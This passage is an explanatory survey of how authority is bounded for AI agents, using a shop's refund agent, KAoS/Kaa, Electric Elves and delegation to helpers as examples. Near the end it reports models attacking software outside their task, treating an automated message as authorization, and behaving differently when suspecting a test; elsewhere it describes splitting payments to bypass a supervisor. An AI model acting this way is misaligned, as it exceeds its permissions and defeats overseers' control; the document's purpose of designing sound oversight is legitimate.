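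On Safin and Balta's grid, the refund agent ranks higher because it has more agency and the same autonomy. If the agents are compared by the sets of actions they are permitted, as in KAoS, neither ranks above the other, because each is permitted to do something the other isn't. Safin and Balta say that a higher level of agency typically includes the abilities of the lower ones, but here the refund agent, at level 5, can't change prices. A manager who relied on the grid would watch the refund agent more closely, although the pricing agent could lose five times as much in a day.

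The pricing agent arguably belongs at level 5 too, since the shop can't easily take back goods it has sold too cheaply. The two agents would then be equal on the grid, which would still not show the difference in what they are permitted to do.

Like Sheridan and Verplank's steps, these levels leave out the size of a limit. If the shop raised the refund agent's limit to $5,000 and removed the daily maximum, the agent would still be at L4 with level 5 agency, and at A4 on ExxonMobil's scale.

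Levels can still help a company decide which agents to examine first. Zheng and colleagues use only five on each scale because legal and risk staff take part in the reviews and may ignore a scheme that is too complicated. But a program deciding whether to allow a $230 refund needs to know the action, the amount and the limit, which "L4" doesn't specify.

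## Under what conditions a permission holds

A $200 limit still doesn't fully define the permission. The shop probably wants the agent to pay only if the customer bought the item in the past 30 days, and to stop paying if someone breaks into the payment system. These facts can change from one refund to the next, or between approving a refund and paying it.

### Checks before and during use

Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades. Its oldest models list which user may do what to which file, and each entry stays in force until someone removes it. *Attribute-based access control*, which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined for US federal agencies, checks facts about the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against a set of rules for each request. The shop could allow a refund if the requester is the refund agent, the order is at most 30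 days old, the amount is at most $200 and no security alert is active.

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) extends this to *usage control*, where using a permission can change the facts it depends on. A reader with prepaid credit may open an e-book if the credit covers the price, and opening it reduces the credit. The shop's daily limit can work the same way, since each refund reduces what is left of the day's $1,000.

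Usage control also keeps checking whether a permission holds while someone is using it. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, only ten people may use an object at once. When an eleventh person starts, the system cuts off whoever started first, even though that person has done nothing wrong.

Obligations can apply at any stage. A reader may have to accept a license before opening a file, for example. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022), a survey, also covers obligations that fall due after the use. The refund agent's message to the customer is an obligation of this kind. If the agent fails to send it, the shop can block the next refund but not the one it has already paid. Continuous checks are also less useful for a payment, which is over almost at once, than for a long session. For a payment, the most important thing is to make the last check as late as possible.

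Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that these models assume trusted program code fixes the possible requests in advance. An AI agent, however, chooses its own requests. To check a customer's photo, the refund agent could examine it directly or upload it to an outside image service. The rules might permit every step of both plans, but only the second plan gives the photo to another company. Wei and Xiong therefore want to define an agent's authority by the effects it may have over a whole task, such as who receives which data and how much money it spends, instead of by a list of tools it may call.

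They also note that the outcome of an action can be unknown. If the connection to the bank fails during a $150 refund, the agent can't tell whether it has used $150 of its daily limit. In their model, an agent reserves money from a limit before spending it, so two simultaneous payments can't both use the same dollars. The shop could keep the $150 reserved until the bank confirms whether the refund went through.

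### Four conditions for one action

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, combine several kinds of condition in a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions an agent may take now without asking:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of actions open to the agent, and ∧ means "and". An action a is in the envelope D only if all four conditions hold.

| Condition | What must be true of the action | Example for a $190 refund | What the agent can do if in doubt |
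|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic (σ) | It is what the task calls for | The customer wants her money back, not a replacement | Ask the customer |
| Evidentiary (ε) | It rests on admissible, current evidence | The agent used this year's returns policy | Look up the current version |
| Procedural (π) | It follows a permitted method | The agent checked for earlier refunds first | Carry out the missing check |
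| Institutional (ι) | The agent has the authority for it | The amount is within both limits | Ask the supervisor |

An agent that calculates a refund from last year's returns policy acts outside the envelope, even if the amount hasn't changed and so the refund is correct. Armesto and Kolb call such failures *misclosure*. They expect that more thinking time won't fix them, because the agent would only reason longer from the wrong document.

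The main example is a travel agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, the fare rises by at most $200 and its flight data is less than 15 minutes old. It therefore may not act alone on a fare increase of $150 if it found the price 20 minutes ago.

Armesto and Kolb want the agent to ask when an action is at the boundary of a permission, such as a fare increase close to the cap, and to escalate or refrain when the action is outside it. But four yes-or-no conditions place every action either inside or outside, so a designer who wants a boundary has to define it separately, for example as any increase between $180 and $200.

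As long as the list of possible actions stays the same, making a condition stricter can only shrink the envelope or leave it unchanged, because any action that passes the new test would also have passed the old one. But if the shop starts to require a photo for every refund and also gives the agent a tool for issuing store credit, the envelope may gain an action.

Checking each action separately is also not enough. The refund agent could split the $350 request into payments of $200 and $150. Both are inside the envelope and their total is below the daily limit, but the supervisor would never see a request that was hers to decide. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence of actions. It can, for example, limit the total risk or stop one person from both drafting and approving the same payment.

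### When the agent isn't sure

An agent often has to judge from a customer's message or a retrieved document whether a condition holds. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second definition, with probabilities:

D = {a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))}

- Pr[…] is the probability that all four conditions hold, given what has happened so far and how the principal has specified the task.
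- R(a) is the severity of the action.
- α is the threshold that the probability must reach. It never falls as severity rises.

Suppose the refund agent is 97% sure that each of the four conditions holds, and the conditions are independent. The probability that all four hold is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885. If the shop sets the threshold at 0.8 for a $50 refund and 0.95 for a $190 refund, the agent may pay the $50 but must ask before paying the $190, although both are below its $200 limit.

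One answer isn't enough for the larger refund. If the agent is certain of one condition, the probability rises to about 0.913. Certainty about a second raises it to 0.941, and certainty about a third raises it to 0.97, which passes the threshold.

The result also depends on assuming that the conditions are independent. If the same forged document would cause all four to fail, the probability that all hold is 0.97, and the agent may pay the $190 at once. If no two conditions ever fail together, the probability is 0.88. The agent therefore needs to know how likely the conditions are to fail together, as well as how likely each one is to fail.

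With a threshold of 0.8, the shop accepts some refunds that break a condition. At a probability of 0.885, 11 or 12 of every 100 refunds do. If the shop loses the whole amount each time, the average loss is about $6 for each $50 refund. For each $190 refund it would be about $22, which is a reason for the higher threshold.

A $230 refund certainly exceeds the $200 limit, so it fails the institutional condition. The probability that all four conditions hold is therefore zero, and the refund is outside the envelope however useful it would be. But in the transfer-of-control calculation, enough harm from waiting could outweigh the penalty for exceeding the limit.

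If the other probabilities are the agent's own estimates, overconfidence enlarges its envelope. An agent that reports 99% for each condition gets a total of 0.961 and is allowed to pay the $190 without asking. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed, but they don't explain how a principal should choose the thresholds.

The paper proposes a test but reports no new experiments. The test changes one condition while the task looks the same, for example by replacing the returns policy with an outdated copy. Evaluators would count both unauthorized actions and needless questions, since an agent that always asks never exceeds its authority but isn't very useful.

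### From a ceiling to a single order

Armesto and Kolb's institutional condition takes the agent's limit from the rules in force. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, models how the limit itself should change when the evidence for trusting the agent no longer applies. The example is an agent that trades shares, and the model has six steps:

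1. The principal declares an *authority ceiling*, the most the agent may ever do. The trading agent may place orders of up to $30,000 in three named shares.
2. The system selects the evidence that is both valid and applicable now. One item is a test of the agent's current AI model in normal and somewhat volatile markets, using data at most 30 seconds old.
3. This evidence supports certain claims, for example that the model and the trading strategy are reliable. A broader claim, that the agent can trade safely alone, needs the support of nine narrower ones.
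4. The principal's policy converts the claims into *effective authority*, the part of the ceiling that current conditions and evidence justify. In normal markets, the agent may place orders of up to $10,000 alone.
5. When the agent proposes a particular order, a separate check permits it, denies it, holds it until some requirement is met, or passes it to someone else to decide.
6. The order must also be *feasible*. The account needs enough money, for instance, and the broker's system has to be working.

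The difference between valid and applicable evidence in step 2 is the most useful part of the model. A test report is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired. It is applicable only if present conditions match those of the test. If the shop tested its refund agent on kitchen appliances in May and began selling jewelry in June, the May results would still be valid, but they would be weak grounds for letting the agent judge a claim about a damaged ring. Checking the expiry date wouldn't reveal the problem, because the results would have become inapplicable when the shop's products changed.

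Some conditions bypass the evidence. If the exchange suspends trading, the policy can withdraw permission to place orders directly, whatever the tests showed.

An action can be feasible without being permitted. For example, a broker may offer the account a large loan, but the agent isn't allowed to take it if the ceiling forbids borrowing.

### When neither authority is greater

Shajari describes effective authority with eleven components, including the permitted actions, the value limits, the required approvals and how long the authority lasts. Authority A is contained in authority B, written A ⪯ B, if A is no more permissive than B in any component. B then allows every request that A allows. Effective authority must always be contained in the ceiling.

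This relation is a *partial order*, which means that some pairs have no ranking. The shop could give its agent any of these four authorities:

| Authority | Largest refund | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| W | $200 | Any customer |
| X | $200 | Returning customers |
| Y | $100 | Any customer |
| Z | $100 | Returning customers |

W contains X, Y and Z, and both X and Y contain Z. X and Y are incomparable because each permits a refund that the other forbids. X lets the agent refund $150 to a returning customer, and Y lets it refund $80 to a new customer.

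If the shop moves the agent from X to Y, the agent's limit falls, but it can now pay strangers, who may be more likely to cheat. A manager who looks only at the limit will think that the agent has lost authority. Shajari proposes that a policy for expanding authority should apply to any change that allows even one new request, even if the change is stricter in other ways. The shop would then need evidence that the agent can deal with new customers before it switches from X to Y. A single autonomy score might fall after the switch, which could hide the need for that evidence.

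### Approved under version 41

Authority can change after an agent receives approval but before the action takes effect. Shajari therefore gives each state of effective authority a version number, called an *authority epoch*, and attaches the current number to every approval.

In Shajari's example, the trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, the component that checks it before it takes effect, the version numbers don't match and the order is rejected. Even if the order fits within the new limit, it needs a complete new approval under version 42. A system that reacted only to edited rules would have let the order through, because nobody had edited a rule.

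A second example shows why one version number isn't enough. An agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and it gets approval for an $8,000 order that also needs clearance from the compliance department. The department clears the order but later withdraws the clearance while the order is still in the queue. The $10,000 limit hasn't changed, so neither has the authority version, and an enforcement point that compared only that version would let the order through. Shajari therefore adds an optional second version number, which is updated when something that particular approvals depend on changes.

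| What happens while an order is in the queue | Effective authority | Authority version | Result for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence reduces the trading limit | Shrinks | 41 becomes 42 | Rejected, and needs new approval |
| Compliance withdraws its clearance | Unchanged | Stays at 41 | Rejected only if the system also checks the second number |
| The account runs out of money | Unchanged | Stays at 41 | Permitted, but can't go through |
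| Someone changes the colors of the dashboard | Unchanged | Stays at 41 | Goes through |

The enforcement point also has to make the comparison at the right time. If the shop's refunds wait in a queue until the bank pays them at six o'clock, a check at noon leaves six hours in which the agent's authority can change. A check just before six shortens that gap to a moment, but doesn't remove it unless the bank refuses any payment with an old version number. Once an outside bank has irrevocably accepted a payment, a later change of version can't stop it.

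Shajari's program keeps one version number for the agent's whole authority, so a change to any part of it invalidates every approval still waiting. If the shop stopped the agent from closing accounts, all the refunds in the queue would need new approval. An attacker who could trigger false alarms might use this to block the agent's work repeatedly. Shajari suggests asking for corroboration when a warning is ambiguous and keeping separate version numbers for separate tasks, but has tested neither.

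### Tests with one trading agent

Shajari built the model into an open-source trading program with a simulated broker and ran 48 tests of the trading setup. They cover six scenarios:

- An order for a permitted share reached the broker. The system blocked an order for options, which were outside the agent's scope, and a new type of trade that nobody had listed. In the KAoS robot system, an unlisted action would have gone ahead.
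- Replacing the agent's AI model with one that the existing evidence didn't cover reduced its authority.
- When the market entered a state that the evidence didn't cover, the agent lost permission to trade with real money, and its order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000. It could then only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. Its authority returned when the market did.
- Two policies gave different results from the same evidence. A cautious one set the limit at $1,000 and stopped trading with real money, while a more tolerant one allowed the agent to continue alone with orders of up to $5,000.
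- Changing the look of the dashboard had no effect on authority or on existing approvals.
- The enforcement point rejected an order approved under version 1 after the authority had moved to version 2, and the broker received nothing.

The two policies illustrate that evidence alone doesn't determine how much authority an agent should have. Somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept, and the principal can't use the model to determine whether $1,000 or $5,000 is right.

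The tests confirm that the program follows the model in these cases. They are weaker evidence that the model would protect a real account. Shajari designed the model, the program and the tests, and has applied for patents on related methods. The tests fed each change directly to the system, so they don't show how quickly it would notice a market crash. People also had to specify in advance which evidence depended on which facts. If they had missed a link, the agent's authority would have stayed the same when that fact changed. Shajari did not compare the system with a well-built conventional one that rechecks permissions whenever relevant facts change.

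The program doesn't yet implement several parts of the design. It lacks the second version number, so it can't invalidate the approval of the $8,000 order as the model describes. It also doesn't reduce an agent's authority when the agent starts behaving strangely, and no test shows an agent gaining authority step by step as evidence accumulates. All the reported scenarios concern trading. Shajari wrote another 20 tests with invented security tasks, but doesn't count them as evidence that the model works in other fields.

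### Conditions that nobody can observe

A version number reveals only changes the system has detected. If thieves break into the shop's payment system at three o'clock and the alert arrives at five, every refund issued in those two hours carries the current version number and passes the check.

Evidence can mislead even when it is valid and applicable. An agent that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test, and the results would then overstate how well it behaves with real customers. Shajari suggests also checking whether a test is representative, but the model doesn't yet include this check.

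Shajari also admits that writing a condition into the rules doesn't guarantee that it will be met if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it, and that many social and ethical requirements are of this kind. The shop could make a rule that the agent may refund only honest claims, but the agent can't observe honesty. A computer can enforce the condition that the courier has scanned a returned parcel, but the scan doesn't prove that there was a kettle in it.

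## How the multi-dimensional model compares with transfer of control

In KAoS, an administrator can edit an agent's rules by hand when circumstances change. *Kaa* (Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues, 2005) presents a component, Kaa ("KAoS adjustable autonomy"), that makes some of these changes automatically. Kaa compares expected utilities, as Friday did in Electric Elves. Friday used them to choose who should make a decision and whether to postpone a meeting, while Kaa uses them to choose which of an agent's permissions, obligations or other settings to change.

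### How Kaa chooses

Kaa uses an *influence diagram*, a description of a decision problem that a program can calculate with. The diagram contains the choices, the uncertain facts that bear on them and the value of each outcome, with arrows that show what depends on what. For a diagram with a single decision, the program calculates the expected utility of each possible adjustment:

EU(k) = Σ P(s | e) × U(k, s), added up over every situation s

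- k is an adjustment, such as waiving an obligation. Leaving everything as it is also counts as one.
- e is the evidence, for example what a robot's sensors report.
- P(s | e) is the probability that the situation is s, given that evidence.
- U(k, s) is the value of making adjustment k in situation s.

The program picks the adjustment with the highest value. Kaa combines this calculation with the KAoS ontology, a structured vocabulary that can record, for instance, that beeping and flashing lights are both ways to give a warning.

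Kaa also has to follow rules. Johnson and colleagues describe its adjustments as limited and say they must be consistent with what people have specified. If people have ruled out waiving a certain obligation, Kaa can't waive it, however large the expected benefit.

### A robot that cannot beep

Suppose a rule requires a robot to beep before it moves, and its beeper breaks. The robot still has permission to move, but it can't move without breaking the rule. Kaa could leave the robot where it is, waive the rule, or send a second robot to beep for it. In the table, p is the probability that a person is in the robot's way, and the values are invented.

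| Adjustment | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | The robot stays where it is | 0 |
| Waive the obligation | The robot moves silently, which is worth 10 if the way is clear and −90 if it isn't | 10 − 100p |
| Provide help | The robot waits for the second one to arrive and beep | 6 |

Moving silently is best when p is below 4%. In a room that looks empty, p might be 1%, and the silent move is worth 9. In a busy corridor, p might be 10%, so the silent move is worth 0 and Kaa should send the second robot.

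The robot's owner might forbid Kaa from waiving warnings anywhere people work. Kaa would then send the second robot even to the empty room, which would reduce the value from 9 to 6, but nobody's safety would depend on whether Kaa had estimated p correctly.

A rule that said "warn" instead of "beep" could have avoided the problem, because the robot could then have flashed its lights.

Whichever option Kaa picks, the robot still decides where to go, as it did before the beeper broke. Transferring control could give a person the decision about moving, but that person would face the same three options, which a transfer-of-control model cannot represent.

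### An operator who does not answer

Bradshaw and colleagues demonstrated Kaa in research on clearing naval mines, sponsored by the US Office of Naval Research. Johnson and colleagues describe a project for the same sponsor in which one person managed four robots searching for a clear lane for landing craft to reach the shore. If the robots lost their network connection, software could move them to restore it, but only with the operator's approval, because an unexpected move might alarm her or disrupt the search.

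The operator might not answer, either because she is busy or because the broken connection kept the request from reaching her. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the request can't get through, and that an operator who has received it has a 70% chance of answering in any five-minute period.

| Silence so far | Chance that the request never arrived | Chance of an answer in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
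| None | 20% | 56% |
| Five minutes | 45% | 38% |
| Ten minutes | 74% | 19% |

The earlier result that an agent should sometimes leave a decision with a person permanently depended partly on the chance of an answer staying constant. Here an answer becomes less likely the longer the person takes to respond, so waiting can eventually stop being worthwhile.

At that point, Kaa could waive the need for approval. This resembles Friday's strategy of asking and then acting alone, but Kaa doesn't have to give the robot the whole decision about where to go. Kaa could permit a single move of up to 20 meters, outside any restricted area, and still require approval for the next. Kaa, rather than the robot waiting to move, also judges whether the silence has lasted long enough.

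An operator's failure to respond is a bad reason to waive some rules. In the naval project, a robot that couldn't classify an object had to get help. If Kaa waived that rule because the operator had been away for ten minutes, a landing craft might hit a mine. The principal can let Kaa waive approval for short moves but forbid it from ever doing so for classifications. In the project, a robot's freedom to classify objects itself depended on how competent the operator thought it was, and the rules could be loosened as her confidence grew.

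### Demonstrations without measurements

A project on security robots for transportation used Kaa in two other ways. First, if an operator had closed an area to robots and Kaa detected a fire there, Kaa overrode the closure once so that robots able to help could enter. Second, Kaa changed the robots' permissions when the US government's threat level moved from green to yellow to red.

Neither change requires calculating utilities. "Robots may not enter this area unless there is a fire" is an ordinary rule with a condition, and a separate list of permissions for each color would cover the threat levels. Kaa's method is more useful for exceptions that nobody has written in advance, such as a beeper that fails in a half-empty building. Automatic overrides also create a weakness, because anyone who can set off a false fire alarm can open the closed area to the robots, although a one-time override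 limits the damage.

Johnson and colleagues don't report whether Kaa's adjustments improved the robots' work. They say their next step is to measure the benefits of rule-based control quantitatively. Two years earlier, Jung and colleagues were still working on the formal model of how the ontology and the utility calculation would fit together. The figures in these two papers are about speed. Checking an action against the rules took about ten milliseconds, and adding a new rule usually took less than 340 milliseconds.

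The demonstrations show that a program can change robots' rules while they are working, but not that it chooses well. Its choices depend on probabilities and values that someone has to supply. Electric Elves also depends on such inputs, but a research group worked with its decisions for six months.

### Seven questions from one side

Bradshaw and colleagues also compare their approach with Electric Elves and with TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), a framework that Karen Myers and David Morley developed at the research institute SRI International. In TRAC, a supervisor gives agents standing instructions about when to involve her. An agent might need her permission before abandoning an important task, or have to consult her about where to set up a base.

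The comparison covers seven questions. The table's answers for Electric Elves follow Scerri and colleagues' description of their own system.

| Question | Electric Elves | TRAC | KAoS with Kaa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an adjustment? | Usually the agent | The supervisor | A person or Kaa |
| Why? | The team is likely to gain from a better or faster decision | The supervisor wants a say in certain actions and choices | The situation has changed, or someone trusts the agent more or less than before |
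| What changes? | Who holds a decision, and the timing of shared tasks | Which actions need permission and which choices need consultation | Permissions, obligations, capabilities or possibilities |
| What is the default? | The agent may do whatever its user hasn't forbidden | The agent acts alone | In the robot system, an action goes ahead if no rule applies to it |
| How long does it last? | Until someone decides or control passes on | Until the supervisor withdraws the instruction | For one action, or until someone changes the rule |
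| Who has the last word? | The user, if she answers in time, and otherwise the agent | The supervisor | The people who write the rules |
| Where does enforcement sit? | In the agent's planner | In the program that runs the agent | In a separate component |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Friday usually started a transfer, but users could also delay a meeting from a mobile device or intervene in an auction. In KAoS, people have final authority through the rules they write, but Kaa set one of those rules aside during the fire. People kept final authority in that case only in the sense that they had allowed Kaa to make exceptions.

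The two systems also treat a person's final decision differently. Friday's model assumed that a user's answer was correct. If she asked for 15 more minutes, the model assumed she was certain to arrive on time for the later meeting. KAoS doesn't assume that people are right, but a robot still obeys their rules, even unwise ones. For example, an old rule stopped the robot from coming over to take the astronaut's picture.

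The KAoS group wrote this comparison and chose the questions. Most of them concern how people make, change and enforce rules, which suits KAoS because it was built for managing rules. Questions about how each system weighs the harm of delay, or how long people had used it in their daily work, would have favored Electric Elves.

Scerri and colleagues also favor their own model when they describe earlier methods of adjustable autonomy as committing to one of two very short strategies, either "transfer control and wait" or "act alone". Each group restates other people's work in its own terms and finds it incomplete. It is more informative to translate each model into the other's terms and check how much is preserved.

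### A handover written as rules

Suppose the refund agent receives a $150 claim with a doubtful photo. It is allowed to decide alone, but the shop wants it to ask the supervisor first and to decide by itself if she hasn't answered after five minutes. In the notation for strategies, this is H(5)A. The shop can write it as three rules:

1. *Require:* when the agent doubts a claim, it must ask the supervisor.
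2. *Forbid:* it may not settle the claim during the next five minutes unless she answers.
3. *Require:* if five minutes pass without an answer, it must settle the claim itself.

A coordination change fits the same pattern. The shop could give the supervisor more time by requiring the agent, after five minutes, to tell the customer that the decision will come tomorrow, and by postponing the agent's duty to decide until then.

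In general, the actors in control at a given time are those who then have permission to make the decision:

Control(d, t) = {X : "decide d" ∈ M(X) at time t}

If M(X) is the set of actions permitted to actor X, then transferring control of a decision d from actor A to actor B means removing "decide d" from M(A) and adding it to M(B).

The translation shows a gap in the three rules. After five minutes, the agent gains permission to settle the claim, but the supervisor keeps hers. If she rejects the claim at the moment the agent pays it, both have acted within the rules. The model of Wray and colleagues avoids this conflict because exactly one actor is in control at a time. In KAoS, the shop would need a fourth rule that ends the supervisor's permission when the agent's begins.

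The rules also leave out why five minutes was a good time to wait, which depends on how quickly the supervisor usually answers and how much harm the delay does. If she moves to a busier branch and starts taking ten minutes to answer, the agent will still follow the same three rules and decide most doubtful claims alone. Scerri and colleagues' method would calculate a new strategy from the new response times.

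Size is another obstacle. Someone could in principle write a rule for each of the 2,800 states in Friday's policy for a meeting, but no administrator could read that many rules, and the main advantage of declared rules is that people can read and change them.

### Permissions written as handovers

Scerri and colleagues describe each problem of adjustable autonomy by six items:

⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩

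A is the agent, α is the team's joint activity, and ρ is the agent's role in it. The symbol ≍ stands for the coordination constraints, d for the decision, and E for the actors able to make it. No symbol represents what the decider may choose.

Suppose two shops have refund agents that settle every $150 request alone and at once. The first shop's agent may send money only to the card the customer paid with, while the second's may send it to any account the customer names. Only the second agent can send a refund to a thief who has taken over a customer's email account. The six items are the same for both shops, and so is a log of who decided what and when, so someone who had only the model and the log couldn't tell which shop was taking that risk.

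A defender of the transfer model could reply that the designer has defined the decision too broadly. The first shop could split it in two, so that the agent decides on refunds to the original card and the supervisor decides on refunds to other accounts. The shops would then differ in who decides. Many permissions can be handled this way, because an agent that may not do something alone must often ask someone who may.

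The treatment works less well for an action that nobody may take. The shop might forbid all refunds to accounts in a country under sanctions. The supervisor is able to make that decision, so she belongs in E, but the shop doesn't want the question to reach her. Obligations are also difficult. Sending the customer a message after each refund is a duty, not a decision that could be passed to someone else, so two shops could have different rules about it even if the same party made each decision in both.

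### Constraints in Electric Elves

The six items describe a *pure* model of transfer of control, but Electric Elves also had a tool that let users enter constraints. Scerri and colleagues added it because users sometimes knew things that the designers' probabilities did not reflect, for example that they always answered when they were in the office. Few users could have expressed this as a reward function, and Friday would have needed many meetings to learn it.

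Users could forbid or require a state or an action. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. This kind of constraint limits what Friday may do with a decision it already holds, so it works like a permission in KAoS. In certain situations, such as when the user was in the office at the time of the meeting, others forbade every action except asking, which settles who decides.

The constraints have an exact meaning. If a user forbids action a in state s, then Friday's policy must satisfy

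Pr(Friday ever reaches s and takes a there | policy) = 0

For a required action, the probability must be 1. These constraints are strict limits, not penalties. Scerri and colleagues extended value iteration to find the best policy that meets all of them, and proved the method correct.

Constraints can also rule out actions that no user mentioned. If a user's constraints together forbid every action in some state, Friday must never enter that state, so any earlier action that might lead there is forbidden too.

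The planner can therefore reveal conflicts that comparing rules would miss. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to decide on a $350 request and also requires a decision on every request before it lapses after twenty minutes. The two demands don't contradict each other. But if the supervisor answers only 60% of the time, every plan that leaves the decision to her has a 40% chance of letting the request lapse, so no plan can meet both demands. The shop could learn this before the first customer writes, and find a second supervisor. In 2004, KAoS could detect contradictions between rules, but Jung and colleagues were still investigating how to work out an action's consequences several steps ahead.

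A required outcome must have a probability of exactly 1, so a supervisor who answered 99.9% of the time would fail the test. A shop would probably want to set a tolerance.

The proof also covers only the plan, so it depends on how accurately the model describes the world. A ban on lunchtime meetings works only if Friday has the right time for the meeting. Users could write constraints only about facts that the model recorded, such as the time, the user's location and the status of the meeting. They couldn't forbid Friday from volunteering them for a talk on a subject they disliked unless someone first added the talk's subject to the model.

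### What the action sets lack

The KAoS action sets describe a single situation and don't record how long it has lasted. Suppose the supervisor hasn't answered the request for $350. The refund agent may wait, ask again or message the customer, and these options are the same after one minute as after nineteen, when the request is about to lapse. Designers could add a rule for the last few minutes, but the sets would still not show how much the customer's patience is worth.

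They also don't represent probabilities. Closing an account counts as jointly achievable whether the supervisor responds to 99% of the agent's forms or 60%, though the difference matters a great deal to a customer who wants to leave.

Kaa's influence diagram adds probabilities for uncertain facts and values for outcomes, including delays. Kaa therefore doesn't show that the multi-dimensional model's sets can replace an expected-utility calculation. The KAoS group needed such a calculation as soon as it wanted a program to choose between adjustments.

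Scerri and colleagues' planner has the advantage of comparing whole sequences of actions, such as asking, postponing the meeting and asking again. An influence diagram with one decision compares only the options for what to do now. Designers can add later decisions to the diagram, but it becomes much larger with each one.

The two models mostly cover different decisions, and a designer can use both. Permissions and obligations determine which options the agent has, and the system chooses among them by comparing their utilities. Electric Elves and KAoS both combine the two models, but Electric Elves started with calculations of utility and added constraints, while KAoS started with permissions and obligations and added calculations of utility through Kaa.

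### Who enforces the rules

In Electric Elves, the program that plans Friday's actions also applies the constraints. In KAoS, a component called a *guard* sits on each robot's platform and checks actions as the robot attempts them. The robot's software doesn't have to contain the rules, and Jung and colleagues stress that it doesn't have to cooperate either. The guard therefore protects people from an agent whose developers made mistakes or had bad intentions.

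Johnson and colleagues argue for outside checks by citing an accident involving an unmanned aircraft. Its operators knew the speed limits for taxiing, but the aircraft had no information about them. When it received an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots, it carried it out. An outside check with a speed limit could have blocked the command. A limit in the aircraft's own software could have done the same, but its developers would have had to think of it beforehand, whereas an operator can add an outside rule later.

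Outside checks have drawbacks. Someone has to write a translation layer for each type of robot so that the guard can identify the robot's next action. Checks also add delay. Ten milliseconds doesn't matter for a refund, but Johnson and colleagues don't recommend their rules for low-level control with tight time limits, such as keeping a robot balanced. Guards keep a local copy of the rules, so they can still enforce them if the robot loses its connection, but they won't receive any rules added after that.

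An outside check alone can stop an agent only at the last moment. The refund agent, for example, might question a customer for twenty minutes before finding that it isn't allowed to pay her. KAoS therefore lets agents consult the rules in advance and plan within them. In the naval demonstration, the operator closed an area while the robots were working, and they planned return routes that avoided it. Safety didn't depend on this planning, because the guard would have checked their moves anyway.

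How much a principal can rely on an agent to follow its own rules depends on how the agent works. Friday followed a policy that an algorithm had shown to satisfy the constraints. An agent built on a language model is guided by instructions and training, without comparable proof that it will follow its rules.

In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that was not part of its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that in later simulations, the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

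*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tests of an OpenAI model with its cyber safeguards off. A more explicit ban on internet access made unsanctioned actions less frequent but didn't end them. The model often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as authorization, which shows that a model can consider the limits of its task and still exceed them. The model may have done some of this because it suspected that it was in a simulation, so the results don't show how often it would act this way in ordinary work.

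For a refund agent built on a language model, a check outside the agent should therefore enforce the $200 limit, preferably at the bank. The instructions should also state the limit, so that the agent doesn't promise customers money it can't pay. Rules that need judgment are harder to check from outside. A program can compare $230 with $200, but it can't easily tell whether the agent has treated a grieving customer with tact, so the shop has to rely on the agent and read some of its messages afterwards.

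Even a perfect check covers only the actions that pass through it. If the refund agent can ask another program to make a payment, and that program has its own access to the bank, the check on the refund agent's payments does not cover that payment.

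## When an agent passes its authority on

On a busy day, the refund agent might appoint helpers, such as one agent that judges customers' photos and another that makes payments. The shop has given permissions only to the refund agent, so it has to pass some of them on to its helpers. Papers on this subject call the appointing agent the *parent* and its helper the *child*.

### What a helper may receive

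The basic rule is that a helper's authority must lie within its parent's. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running many agents together, breaks this rule into four conditions:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Perm(child) ⊆ Perm(parent) | The refund agent can't let a helper set prices, because it may not set them itself |
| Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent) | If the refund agent handles only online orders, so does the helper |
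| B(child) ≤ B_remaining(parent) | Once the refund agent has paid out $300 of its $1,000, a helper's budget can be at most $700 |
| t_end(child) ≤ t_end(parent) | If the refund agent's authority ends at six o'clock, so does the helper's, at the latest |

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same rule to the purpose of the work, the kinds of data involved, where results may go and how many further handovers are allowed. In its example, an agent that summarizes confidential contracts appoints a helper to format the summary. If the agent tries to let the helper send the summary to an outside web address that the agent itself is not allowed to use, the system rejects the appointment before the helper starts work.

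Systems differ in how they treat a parent agent that tries to pass on more authority than it has. Suppose the refund agent, which can issue refunds of up to $200, wants to appoint a standard payment helper whose role includes refunds of up to $500. *L3M* (2026), software for running agents that create other agents, would refuse the request. Under *Bounded Agents* (2026), the helper would get only the overlap between its role and its parent's authority, which is refunds of up to $200. Granting the overlap lets work continue, but the helper may accept a job it can't finish, whereas a refusal reveals the mistake earlier.

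The basic rule limits only what a parent passes on, so it doesn't cover a payment program with its own access to the bank. If the refund agent requests a $350 refund and that program issues it using its permission to pay suppliers, the refund agent has in effect exceeded its limit. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone gets a program to misuse permissions it validly holds. To prevent it, the payment program has to check each request against the limit of whoever made it, not its own.

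### Two helpers with $600 each

Suppose the refund agent, which may pay out $1,000 a day, lets two helpers pay out up to $600 a day each. Each limit is below $1,000, so both appointments satisfy the basic rule, but together the helpers can pay out $1,200 a day. If the refund agent also pays out its full $1,000, the daily total reaches $2,200.

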